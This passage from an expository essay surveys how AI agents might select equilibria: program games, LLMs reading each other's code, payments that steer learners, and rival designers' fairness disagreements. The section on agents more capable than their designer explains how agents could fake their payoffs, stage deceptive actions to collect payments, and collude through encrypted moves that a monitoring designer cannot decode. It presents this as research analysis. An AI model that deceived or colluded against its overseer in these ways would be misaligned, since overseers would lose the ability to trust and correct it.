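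With nested simulations, an agent never knows whether it is real. If it defects in a simulation, the agents one level up see this and can defect in response, and so on up to the real agents. A single simulation would not work, because agents who had seen one would know they were real and would defect.

Kovarik and colleagues proved that this setting is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The chance of another simulation serves as the discount factor, so a 1% chance of refusal corresponds to δ = 0.99. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used so far, grim trigger sustains cooperation if the chance of refusal is at most 50%.

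The bad equilibria of the repeated game also exist when agents can simulate each other. Kovarik and colleagues mention one in which an agent has to accept exploitation whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten. With a 1% chance of refusal, this would happen about 10% of the time, giving the exploited agent an average payoff of about 2.7 and the other about 3.2.

### Language models that read each other's programs

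Programs that analyse arbitrary code used to be hard to write. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly. Language models have made such analysis more practical.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand strategies written as code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% when the researchers replaced all names in the code with meaningless ones.

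Errors at this rate need not prevent cooperation. Suppose two agents each cooperate if they judge the other to be a conditional cooperator, and each has an independent 12% chance of misjudging the other. They average about 2.87 each, while a constant defector would average only 1.48 against one of them. Constant defection is the better choice only if the error rate exceeds about 37%. But this calculation assumes errors are random. A player who wanted to exploit others would write code that was easy to misread, and the benchmark did not test programs written to deceive the model reading them.

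In their main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write Python programs to play against each other. They told some agents only to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pairing played ten runs, and in each run the agents had ten opportunities to write a new program. Before writing, an agent could see the opponent's previous program and the results so far. When the new program ran, it could read the opponent's current code.

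The programs played either ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for each coin she collects and loses 2 when the other player collects a coin of her colour.

All three types did best with partners who had the cooperative instructions. The other two types exploited these partners only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated how a population would change if types with above-average payoffs became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an entirely cooperative population was stable, but so was an entirely deceptive one, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

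It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first of the ten attempts and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to an opponent's moves, not its code. Each program played ten rounds, so the experiment also did not test cooperation in a single round.

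Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini write a program in response to another agent's code and then improve it using scores and error messages. The two agents took turns doing this, and in three games where both always received the same payoff, they quickly reached the best outcome. One was the "climbing game", in which the best outcome gives each player 11, but a player who aims for it can get −30 if the other chooses differently.

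In a harder game, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, performance was unstable and fell in later stages. Lin and colleagues' procedure kept the pair of programs that earned the most in total, so the designers had in effect built equilibrium selection into the method. None of the four games involved a conflict of interest.

Glass replaced code with strategies written in ordinary language. In each encounter, Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether one strategy, given the text of the other, would split 60 units equally or keep them all. Of the nine strategies, "Mirror", which shares if and only if the other would share with it, scored highest, and the one that always kept everything came last. Everyone keeping everything was still a Nash equilibrium, since no strategy could do better against such opponents.

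Glass simulated strong selection from 2,000 random starting populations, and all of them ended in one of two cooperative states. In about 80% of cases, the survivors included a strategy that punished unconditional sharers, and those sharers almost disappeared. In the rest, the survivors included a strategy that protected unconditional sharers. These results depend on the nine strategies Glass included, and he banned secret signals between strategies.

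The judge also selected an equilibrium. When Mirror meets Mirror, their instructions allow either that both share or that both keep everything. Claude, as the judge, chose sharing, and so did two other models that Glass tried. He attributes this to "a disposition of the arena", not to the strategies. The outcome therefore depended on how the judge resolved the ambiguity, just as the outcome in a game with a reflective oracle depends on the oracle.

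### Who could read a superintelligent agent?

Critch describes access to each other's source code as extreme for two humans but trivial for computer systems. Even if the code is easy to obtain, it may be hard to understand. Current AI systems are mostly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters. Lin and colleagues note that two networks can behave alike with very different parameters, so comparing the parameters reveals little. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything about a large network's output. Superintelligent agents would be better at this analysis, but they would also have more complex agents to analyse.

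An agent can simulate another agent's code without understanding it, but the simulated agent must not be able to tell that it is in a simulation. An agent that could tell would cooperate when simulated and defect in reality, which would give it a payoff of 5 against ε-grounded FairBot. Superintelligent agents might be particularly hard to fool, and simulating them could also take a great deal of computation.

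Partial transparency may be enough for cooperation if what agents can see of each other reveals how they will act. Duclaux and colleagues studied agents that receive only some information about each other. They proved that if each player can change what her program does without changing what the other observes, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. For example, if an agent published most of its code but the hidden part could override the rest, cooperation would fail. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency increased cooperation, but they leave open whether it does so in general.

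It also matters who can read whom. Suppose only the first player can read the other's program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation still fails, because the first player could defect and the second player's program could not respond. In the Stag Hunt and Chicken, a readable program works like a visible commitment. This is enough for both players to hunt the stag, but in Chicken it favours the driver whose program is read, so each driver would like the other to read their program but might prefer not to read the other's.

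Agents from the same developer are the most likely to have access to each other's code, and copies of one system would already know it. Rival developers might refuse to reveal their systems' code for commercial or security reasons. Even if they agreed, each would need assurance that the code it saw was the code running, and that nobody could replace it before the agents acted. Humans have no source code to submit, so whether they could take part in such agreements is a separate question.

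## How one designer can remove bad equilibria by changing the game

A designer who sets the rules before play begins can find an equilibrium she likes, recommend it to the agents, and then change the payoffs so that no other equilibrium exists.

### Finding a good equilibrium

A designer can list the equilibria of a game as small as the Stag Hunt by hand, but in a large game it can be extremely hard even to find out whether a good one exists. Gilboa and Zemel proved results of this kind in 1989, and Conitzer and Sandholm strengthened them in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2002) by turning logic puzzles into two-player games.

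Each puzzle is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false, and it has a solution if some assignment meets all the conditions. In the corresponding game, each player has a fallback option, and both choosing it is an equilibrium that gives each player 0. If the puzzle has a solution, the game also has an equilibrium that gives each player 1. If the puzzle has no solution, both choosing the fallback is the only equilibrium. A fast way to tell whether a game has a good equilibrium would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether a puzzle has a solution, which is the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

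A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 conditions becomes a game with 701 options per player. The payoff table has about half a million cells, which is small for a computer, but the puzzle has about 10³⁰ possible assignments to try.

Superintelligence would not remove this difficulty. Unless P = NP, which is widely doubted, no method is fast on every large game. If the work doubles with each extra variable, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more variables. But these limits apply to the worst cases. Existing programs solve most puzzles with 100 variables in seconds because they do not try the assignments one by one. The games that agents face may be easier still.

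A good equilibrium is also much easier to check than to find, since the designer only has to compare each player's payoff with what that player could get by switching strategies. She could therefore let more capable agents search for one and check their answer herself, though it would be harder to check whether they had withheld a better equilibrium.

Even if players found the good equilibrium, they might not keep to it. In Conitzer and Sandholm's games, a player who chooses the fallback does just as well as he would by keeping to the good equilibrium if the other player keeps to it, and better if the other player chooses the fallback too. The slightest doubt that the other player will keep to the good equilibrium would therefore make a player abandon it.

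Repetition can make an equilibrium easier to find, because the folk theorem nearly provides a procedure for constructing one. With two players, the designer picks feasible payoffs above both minimax values and then calculates how each player can punish the other. Calculating the punishments amounts to solving a two-player zero-sum game, which can be done quickly. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives an algorithm for two-player repeated games whose running time is polynomial in the size of the game.

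Repeated games with three players are harder to solve than those with two. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2008) that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is as hard as finding one in a two-player game played once, a problem with no known fast general method.

One difficulty is that two players may have to punish the third together. Suppose the third player tries to leave through one of two doors, and the other two can stop her only if both stand at the door she picks. If they choose a door together by tossing a coin that only they can see, she escapes half the time. If each tosses a separate coin, both are at her door only a quarter of the time, so she escapes three times in four.

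Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) argue in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* that the players punishing a deviator can create a shared secret even if everyone sees all their moves. In their equilibrium, the players repeat a fixed sequence of moves. If one of them deviates, the others use their moves to send each other encrypted messages, agree on a secret random number and use it to coordinate the punishment. With this method, a designer can quickly find an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of players. The players must remember earlier rounds and be unable to break the encryption. Most cryptographers believe that ordinary computers cannot break it, but nobody has proved this.

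A designer who controls the timing of moves can also make the players take turns. *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (Roth, Balcan and colleagues, 2010) gives a method that quickly finds approximate equilibria in such games for any number of players. Taking turns also kept the prisoners with the hundred dials from reaching their worst equilibria.

### Recommending it

Once the designer has found a good equilibrium, she can tell each agent what to do. If she tells them privately, she can reach outcomes better than any Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, the pure equilibria give the two drivers 9 in total and the mixed one gives them 9.33. Suppose a mediator randomly picks one of three recommendations: both drivers swerve (probability 1/2), only the first swerves (1/4), or only the second swerves (1/4). Each driver hears only what she herself should do.

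A driver whose recommendation is to go straight knows that the other's is to swerve, so she gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by swerving. A driver whose recommendation is to swerve thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other will swerve too. If she obeys, she expects

(2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 2) = 14/3,

and if she goes straight, she expects 2/3 × 7 = 14/3. She has no reason to disobey, so this is a correlated equilibrium. The drivers never crash, and they get 5.25 each, or 10.5 in total.

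No correlated equilibrium of this game has a higher total payoff. If the mediator recommended more often that both drivers swerve, a driver told to swerve would be more confident that the other would swerve too, and would gain by driving on. The recommendations have to be private because a driver who knew the other had been told to swerve would also gain by driving on.

The best correlated equilibrium is also easier to compute than the best Nash equilibrium. Conditions like the one above are linear in the mediator's probabilities, so the designer can use linear programming, which is fast as long as she can write out the payoff table. But the table grows quickly with the number of players. If each of the hundred prisoners can set any whole number from 30 to 100, the table has about 10¹⁸⁵ cells.

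The designer then has to work from a shorter description of the game. In *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, Barman and Ligett (2015) proved that in general it is NP-hard to find a correlated equilibrium of such a game with a higher total payoff than the worst one. But they also give a fast way to get close to the best total in games where a player's payoff depends only on her own choice and the sum of everyone's choices, as it does for the prisoners.

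A mediator does not remove any equilibria, however. If she tells both players in a stag hunt to choose stag, a player who expects the other to ignore her still does best by choosing hare.

### Making every equilibrium a good one

Full implementation, which means designing a game where every equilibrium has the desired outcome, is much more useful than designing a game with at least one good equilibrium, because it doesn't matter how the agents select an equilibrium.

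If the designer knows the payoffs and can rewrite the rules, she can achieve full implementation simply by removing the option of hunting hare. Full implementation is harder when the outcome she wants depends on preferences that the players know and she does not. The economist Eric Maskin found a condition that her aims must then meet. Suppose she wants outcome A when the players have certain preferences. If their preferences change, but the only outcomes any player now prefers to A are ones that player already preferred to A, she must still want A.

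The proof assumes that A was an equilibrium outcome before the change, so no player could gain by deviating. The change gives nobody a new reason to deviate, so A is still an equilibrium outcome. Full implementation requires every equilibrium outcome to be one the designer wants, so she must still want A.

The judgment of Solomon fails this test. Anna and Bess both claim a baby and know which of them is the mother, and Solomon wants to give the baby to its mother. Each woman most wants the baby herself. The mother would rather let the other woman have it than see it die, while the impostor would rather see it die than let the mother have it.

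If Anna is the mother, Solomon wants to give her the baby. Now suppose Bess is the mother. Anna still likes "Anna gets the baby" best, and Bess ranks it higher than before, because as the mother she prefers it to the baby's death. Neither woman has a new objection to this outcome, so Maskin's condition requires Solomon to still want it. But he now wants Bess to get the baby, so his goal violates the condition. If these are the only three outcomes, he can't design rules under which the mother gets the baby in every equilibrium, whoever she is.

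A designer who wants the highest total payoff has the same problem, because the size of a player's gain can change without affecting how she ranks the outcomes. With three or more players, Maskin's condition is also sufficient if the designer wants every outcome that all the players, or all but one, like best.

### Promises that cost nothing

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a designer who knows the payoffs, sees what everyone does, and can promise payments based on those actions. She cannot change the rules, forbid any option or fine anyone. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that players avoid dominated options, which are never better than one particular alternative and sometimes worse.

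In the Stag Hunt, such a designer can promise 3.5 to anyone who hunts stag alone:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 3.5, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 3.5 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag is now better for each hunter than hunting hare, whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other, and the equilibrium in which both hunt hare no longer exists. Both hunt stag, and the designer pays nothing because neither hunts stag alone.

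A smaller promise also helps. If the designer promises an amount c below 3, a hunter should hunt stag if she thinks the other will do so with probability at least

(3 − c)/(4 − c).

A promise of 2 lowers the confidence she needs to hunt stag from 75% to 50%, and any promise above 2 makes stag risk-dominant. Learning with rare mistakes then favours stag too, even if the designer doesn't control the mistakes.

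Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that the least a designer must pay to secure a particular outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to deviate from it. The designer can therefore secure an outcome without paying anything if and only if it is already an equilibrium.

| Desired outcome | Gain from deviating alone | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt: both hunt stag | None | 0 |
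| Chicken: first driver goes straight, second swerves | None | 0 |
| Chicken: both swerve | 1 for each driver | 2 |
| Quality game: both choose 7 | 1 for each agent | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: both cooperate | 2 for each player | 4 |

Payments can thus repair a game whose only equilibrium is bad. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's quality game, two almost perfectly aligned agents provide a service of quality 0. Humans could get the best possible service by paying 2 per round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation raises the players' total from 2 to 6, and the payments cost as much as that gain of 4.

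If the designer can also make private recommendations, she can implement correlated equilibria for free too. She promises a large payment to any player who follows her recommendation when another player doesn't. In Chicken, a promise of 15 is enough to make following the recommendation the dominant strategy, so both drivers follow it and she secures the total of 10.5 without paying anything. She could pay the drivers 2 to make both of them swerve every time, but this would add only 1.5 to their total.

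A designer can also use promises to protect agents from punishment in a repeated game. Suppose the designer of the hundred-dial game promises to pay every prisoner who sets her dial to 30 exactly enough to make up for the heat the others cause above 30 degrees. A prisoner who always sets 30 is as well off as if everyone did, however the others try to punish her. Any other plan makes her worse off in the rounds when she sets a higher number and no better off in the rest. Always setting 30 is therefore her best plan whatever the others do, and when all the prisoners follow it, the designer owes nothing.

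### Steering agents that learn

Agents that learn by trial and error avoid a dominated option only after experience teaches them to. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) therefore instead assumes that each agent's average regret shrinks toward zero as play continues, which many common learning algorithms guarantee. An agent's regret is the amount by which its total payoff falls short of what the best single strategy would have earned over the same rounds.

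When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, their designer pays an agent 1 + α for playing its part in the target equilibrium if another agent deviates, and α if everyone plays their part. The 1 works like the promise of 3.5 to the hunters. The small bonus α ensures that an agent always earns less by deviating. Without it, another strategy could be just as good as the target, and a learner would have no reason to avoid it.

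Unlike the promise to the hunters, this scheme costs money even when everyone complies. Zhang and colleagues describe agents who go back to a bad equilibrium whenever the payments on offer allow it. The designer has to pay them more than 1/2 each time she moves them away from it, so any fixed total budget eventually runs out. But the average payment per round can fall toward zero.

For two agents whose regret after T rounds is at most √T, the guarantees are as follows:

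| Rounds | Share of rounds away from the target, at most | Average payment to each agent, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9% | 0.18 |
| 100 million | 2.8% | 0.057 |
| 10 billion | 0.9% | 0.018 |

The researchers did not try to make these bounds tight, so steering may work much faster in practice. Agents that played a million rounds a second would finish 10 billion rounds in under three hours. But the guarantees are useless for a decision that agents face only once or a few times.

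Steering is harder if the game has several stages and the designer sees only what happened, not what the agents would have done in other circumstances. Zhang and colleagues show this with a larger stag hunt. In most rounds, a randomly picked hunter chooses alone and gets 1/2 for hare and 0 for stag. In the remaining rounds, the hunters choose one after another, and each gets 1 if all choose stag. No hunter knows which kind of round she is in.

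If the designer rewards a hunter for choosing stag alone, she has to keep paying even after everyone has learned to hunt stag. The only other useful reward is for a hunter who goes first in a group and chooses stag before the next hunter chooses hare. This happens so rarely that, with ten hunters, the reward has to be more than 5, which is five times the highest payoff in the game, and more hunters require a larger one. Steering is still possible if the payments can grow as large as necessary, but it is slower. Halving the bounds takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times in a simple game like the original Stag Hunt.

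All this requires the designer to know the payoffs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn them in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*. The designer offers an agent a payment for each of its options. After every round, she lowers the offer for the option the agent chose relative to the others. On average, the offers settle where the agent is indifferent between its options, so they reveal its preferences. Suppose a stag hunter's partner always hunts hare because the designer pays him to follow a signal. The average offer to the hunter for stag ends up 3 higher than the offer for hare, because a hare is worth 3 more to the hunter than hunting stag alone. Halving the error in the designer's estimates takes about four times as many rounds.

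With this method, the designer learns only how an agent's payoffs differ between its own options, not which equilibrium the agents would like best. Suppose each hunter got 1 if both hunted stag, 3 if both hunted hare, and 0 if their choices differed. A hunter would still gain 1 by choosing stag over hare if the other hunted stag, and lose 3 if the other hunted hare. Both hunters would behave as they did in the original game, but they would now prefer the hare equilibrium. The designer therefore needs another way to decide which outcome is good. Once she has decided, she can steer the agents, over enough rounds, almost as well as if she had known their payoffs from the start.

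### When the agents are more capable than the designer

The promise to the stag hunters should work better on superintelligent agents than on people, who might not notice that stag has become the better choice. It could fail if the designer knows or sees too little, if the agents don't believe her, or if they act together.

In the Stag Hunt, the designer does not need to know the payoffs exactly. A promise of 3.5 works as long as a hare is worth less than 3.5. But when players have private information, it may be that no payments work, however large. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, a player knows which of two situations she is in, while the designer sees only the player's action. To get the right action in one situation, the designer must pay at least 7 more for the first action than for the second. In the other, the designer must pay at least 1 more for the second than for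 the first, so no pair of payments works in both situations.

A capable agent might also mislead the designer about its payoffs. The method for learning them assumes that agents do not try to influence later offers. Suppose a hunter behaves as if a hare were worth 5 to her. The designer concludes that this hunter will hunt stag only if paid at least 1 per round. If the hunter gives up 1 per round for a thousand rounds to create this impression, she recovers the loss over the next thousand rounds and profits after that. The no-regret assumption excludes such behaviour, but an agent that plans ahead has an incentive to try it.

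Accidental observation errors do little harm. If the designer misreads each hunter's choice 2% of the time, she pays out about 0.14 per round by mistake, and stag is still the dominant choice. Deception is much more dangerous. Two hunters who both hunt stag, but make it look as if one of them hunted hare, get 8 from the stag and 3.5 from the designer. Agents more capable than their overseer may be able to deceive her this way, especially if she relies on them for information.

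The hunters also have to believe that the designer would pay. Once somebody has hunted stag alone, she gains nothing in that round by paying, so her promise could be as empty as the threats that subgame perfection rules out. If the hunters think she is only 50% likely to pay, she has to promise more than 6.

She could make the promise credible by depositing the money with a third party, and legal rights for AI systems might let agents enforce the promise. The deposit has to cover the most she could owe, even if she never expects to pay. In the dial game, she owes the most when half the prisoners set 100, because she must then compensate each of the other fifty for 35 degrees of heat. She also needs something that the agents want and cannot take from her. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that payments and payoffs are measured in the same monetary unit, which may not be true for a superintelligent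 agent with unusual goals.

A dominant strategy protects only against agents who deviate alone, and Monderer and Tennenholtz leave collusion as an open problem. In their opening example, two agents choose between a fast service and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast service gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow service gets 4. If they share a service, each gets 3 from the fast one or 2 from the slow one. The designer wants the first agent on the fast service and the second on the slow one. She promises to pay the first agent 10 if both choose fast, and the second agent 10 if both choose slow.

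If the agents comply, they get 10 in total and the designer pays nothing. If they agree to both choose fast, they get 16, including 10 from the designer. The first agent gains 7 and the second loses 1, so the first can compensate the second and still come out ahead. If the designer had promised payments slightly above 1 and 4, the same choices would have been dominant, and collusion would have lowered the agents' total.

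A designer should therefore promise no more than she needs to. Two stag hunters who stage a lone hunt to collect the 3.5 get only 6.5 between them, less than the 8 from hunting stag together, but a promise above 5 would make staging profitable. In the dial game, no group of any size can profit by staging a claim to the exact compensation, because a prisoner who turns up her dial gets no compensation for the extra heat, and the others only break even.

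Steering has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees hold even if one central program chooses for all the agents, as long as each agent on its own has little regret. They no longer apply if a group lets one member lose so that the others can gain more. The designer might not catch such a plan by monitoring what the agents say to each other, because they could agree on it through the encrypted exchange that Halpern and colleagues describe, which consists entirely of ordinary moves in the game that the designer could see but not decode.

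## When several designers each choose an agent

A single designer can remove bad equilibria because nobody else sets the rules. If rival companies or governments each deploy their own agent, no one controls the whole game, and what each should build depends on what the others build. Choosing an agent is then itself a game among the designers, and it can also have many equilibria.

### The learning game

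Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, models this situation as a "learning game" between designers. A designer's strategy is the learning algorithm she gives her agent, a complete rule that turns everything the agent has observed into its next action. The designers deploy their agents at the same time, and each designer's payoff is the discounted total of what her agent then earns for her. Clifton assumes that every agent wants exactly what its designer wants, so any failure comes from poor coordination, not misaligned agents.

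Let σ be a set of algorithms, one per designer, and let Vᵢ(σ) be designer i's payoff. The set is a "learning equilibrium" if

Vᵢ(σ) ≥ Vᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)

for every designer i and every other algorithm σ′ᵢ she could have deployed while the others kept theirs (σ₋ᵢ). Clifton wants the designers to reach a learning equilibrium that is also the best outcome by an agreed measure of welfare, such as the total payoff. A suitable welfare measure makes the outcome acceptable to all of them, and the equilibrium condition means that nobody gains by secretly deploying something else.

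Designers who agree on the measure may still choose incompatible agents, because several sets of algorithms may score equally well by it. Suppose two designers agree that their agents should take turns driving straight in a repeated game of Chicken, but not on who goes first. If both agents drive straight in the odd-numbered rounds, they crash every other round, even though each follows a strategy from a fair equilibrium.

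### Rival fair solutions

The designers may also disagree about what is fair. In Clifton's asymmetric version of Chicken, the first player gets 5 and the second gets −1 if only the second swerves. If only the first swerves, they get −1.5 and 2. When they repeat the game, the folk theorem allows any feasible averages above their minimax values of −1.5 and −1. Suppose exactly one player swerves in each round. Different principles then recommend different shares of the rounds for the first player to drive straight:

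| Principle | First player drives straight in | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Every round | 5, −1 |
| Taking turns | 1/2 of rounds | 1.75, 0.5 |
| Equal payoffs | 7/19 of rounds | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Equal gains over minimax | 6/19 of rounds | 0.55, 1.05 |

Clifton discusses taking turns and equal payoffs, and notes that the second player might demand more because she can hurt the first player more than he can hurt her. The last row gives one way to turn that demand into a rule.

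Each principle is defensible, but agents that follow different ones collide. If the first agent expects to go straight in half the rounds and the second expects to do so in 12/19 of them, they crash in at least 13% of rounds. Each may also see the other going straight more often than it expects, treat this as a deviation, and punish it, which causes more crashes. A developer therefore cannot establish that an agent is safe by testing it alone or against copies of itself.

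### Different beliefs about a threat

Even designers who agree on what is fair may build agents that start with different beliefs. Clifton calls this the prior selection problem. A prior is the probability an agent assigns to something before it sees the relevant evidence. In his example, one agent may threaten another to extract resources. Some threateners can commit to carrying out a threat while others can only bluff, and the target can't tell which kind it faces.

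Suppose giving in costs the target 10, and suffering the threatened harm costs it 40. The target should give in if it thinks the threatener is more than 10/40 = 25% likely to have bound itself. A threatener that can bind itself does so only if it expects the target to give in, and it assumes that the target shares its own estimate of this probability. The threatener therefore carries out the threat if

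target's estimate < (cost of giving in) / (cost of the harm) < threatener's estimate.

For example, if the target's estimate is 10% and the threatener's is 40%, the target refuses, and the threatener, who expected it to give in, carries out the threat. Both end up worse off than if the target had given in.

With a common estimate, this cannot happen. If both agents use 40%, the target pays, and if both use 10%, a threatener that would have to follow through makes no threat. The target is better off by 10 in the second case, so a designer who expects her agent to receive threats would want the common estimate to be low. Choosing a prior is therefore also partly a bargaining problem. Clifton warns that agents would have an incentive to misreport their estimates if they averaged them. He suggests that designers instead agree beforehand on a formula that scores how well an estimate fits the evidence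 both agents have seen, and have both agents adopt the estimate that scores best.

Evidence alone may not make the estimates converge. Clifton explains in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* that several models of another agent can fit the same observations. For example, if a rival's threats have always worked, it has never had to carry one out, so its record looks the same whether or not it was bluffing.

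A common prior does not always select an equilibrium either. In a war of attrition, two sides incur losses by holding out until one gives up, and each may know something about its own position that the other does not. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) explains that this game generally has a continuum of equilibria. Under some conditions, these equilibria differ in how aggressive one side is relative to the other, which rival designers would disagree about.

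### Why not deploy one agent?

Rohin Shah, who summarised Clifton's post for the Alignment Newsletter, argued in the comments that both problems result from not knowing enough about one's partner. Clifton replied that designers can, at least in theory, coordinate so that their agents do know their partners. Shah answered that designers who could coordinate this closely would deploy one agent instead of two. He also thought that analysing optimal agents encourages solutions that would fail in practice. He found it odd to start from a heuristic, such as agreeing on a welfare function, and then assume optimal play.

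Clifton replied to the last point that he knew of no good notion of optimality that is independent of what the other players do. The designers need some way to select among the equilibria, and they can use a welfare function to select one that they all accept. He had already granted in the post that a single joint agent would avoid the enforcement problem, but he was unsure how likely designers were to build one.

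Shah's objection is strong against full coordination, since designers who can specify each other's algorithms in detail have already done most of what building a joint agent requires. It is weaker against partial coordination, because rivals may not trust anyone to run a joint agent and, as another commenter pointed out, designers may be able to settle in advance only a small share of the questions their agents will face. In Clifton's more modest proposal, which fits this case, the designers agree only on how their agents will bargain in the highest-stakes encounters, including how to judge whether a proposal is fair and what happens to an agent that rejects the fairest one.

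### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested what happens when agents learn different standards of fairness before they meet. Their simplest game is an asymmetric version of the Battle of the Sexes, which they call Bach or Stravinsky:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
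| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The total payoff is highest, at 5, when both agents choose Bach. The worse-off agent does best when both choose Stravinsky, which gives each of them 2. If they choose between the two by a coin toss that both can see, they get 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their average payoffs. If one agent is trained to maximise the total and the other to help the worse-off player, the first will choose Bach and the second will choose Stravinsky, so both get 0 even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

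In a symmetric version, where the two equilibria have payoffs (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial standard leads to the coin toss. Fairness standards can also rule out some unreasonable demands in asymmetric games. For example, if the payoffs were (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial standard would support the second equilibrium. The choice is difficult when several reasonable standards conflict.

Stastny and colleagues used two kinds of learning algorithm that often achieve cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first anticipates how the other agent learns. The second learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen measure of welfare, and a punishment policy that it switches to when its partner deviates from the cooperative policy.

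They also built a more complex game in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. The agents can take some coins only by moving onto them together, which gives the highest total payoff but benefits one agent more. An agent can also take a coin of its own colour without the other agent. A standard that gives weight to inequality would sometimes let the disadvantaged agent do this without retaliation. An agent trained only on the total payoff would treat the same action as a defection and punish it.

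Both kinds of algorithm failed to cooperate in games where reasonable standards conflicted. Stastny and colleagues then developed "norm-adaptive" agents, which can act on more than one standard and look for one that their partner also accepts. These agents cooperated significantly more. The agents in the experiments were simple compared with current systems, so the results demonstrate the problem but provide little evidence of how often it would arise between current systems.

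Flexibility has a cost, because others can exploit an agent that accepts any standard. Suppose each designer in the Bach or Stravinsky game can build an agent that insists on her preferred composer or a flexible one that accepts either, and two flexible agents toss a coin. The designers' payoffs are then:

| | Flexible | Insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

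This is a game of Chicken. Each designer does best to build an insistent agent if she expects the other's to be flexible, and a flexible agent if she expects the other's to be insistent. The problem of selecting an equilibrium has therefore moved from the agents to their designers. Stastny and colleagues likewise conclude that norm-adaptive agents cannot eliminate the trade-off between cooperating with many kinds of partner and being hard to exploit.

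### Improvements that leave the winner undecided

Designers who cannot agree on an equilibrium may still be able to make every outcome better. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed the "safe Pareto improvement", a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every designer at least as well off as she would have been, however the agents would have played the original game. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory. The parties could instead tell their agents to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

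Most changes are not safe in this sense. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes a choice between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and letting them play a trivial game that pays each $5. The better option for Alice depends on who would have swerved in Chicken.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through a version of Chicken in which the second player has a third option, to concede:

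| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second player never concedes, because swerving is always better for her. But conceding produces the highest total, 8, and the players can share it if they can pay each other.

Before the game, the designers sign a binding agreement that their agents will first play a "token game". Each agent privately writes down "dare" or "swerve", and then both reveal what they wrote. The words affect what happens next only through the agreement. If at most one agent wrote "dare", the second player concedes and the first pays her part of the 8. If both wrote "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

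| What the agents write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first "dare" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This changes no player's preference between any two options, so the token game has the same equilibria as the original game with the third option removed. In the mixed equilibrium, for instance, each player swerves with probability 5/6 in both games. If the agents play the token game as they would have played the original, neither designer can end up worse off.

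An ordinary compromise, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves, might fail here. The toss would give each designer 3 on average, but if each expected the other to swerve by default, each would expect 5 and refuse. Each might also claim to expect this even if she didn't. Under the token agreement, a designer who is certain she would have won still gets her 5, so her expectations give her no reason to refuse.

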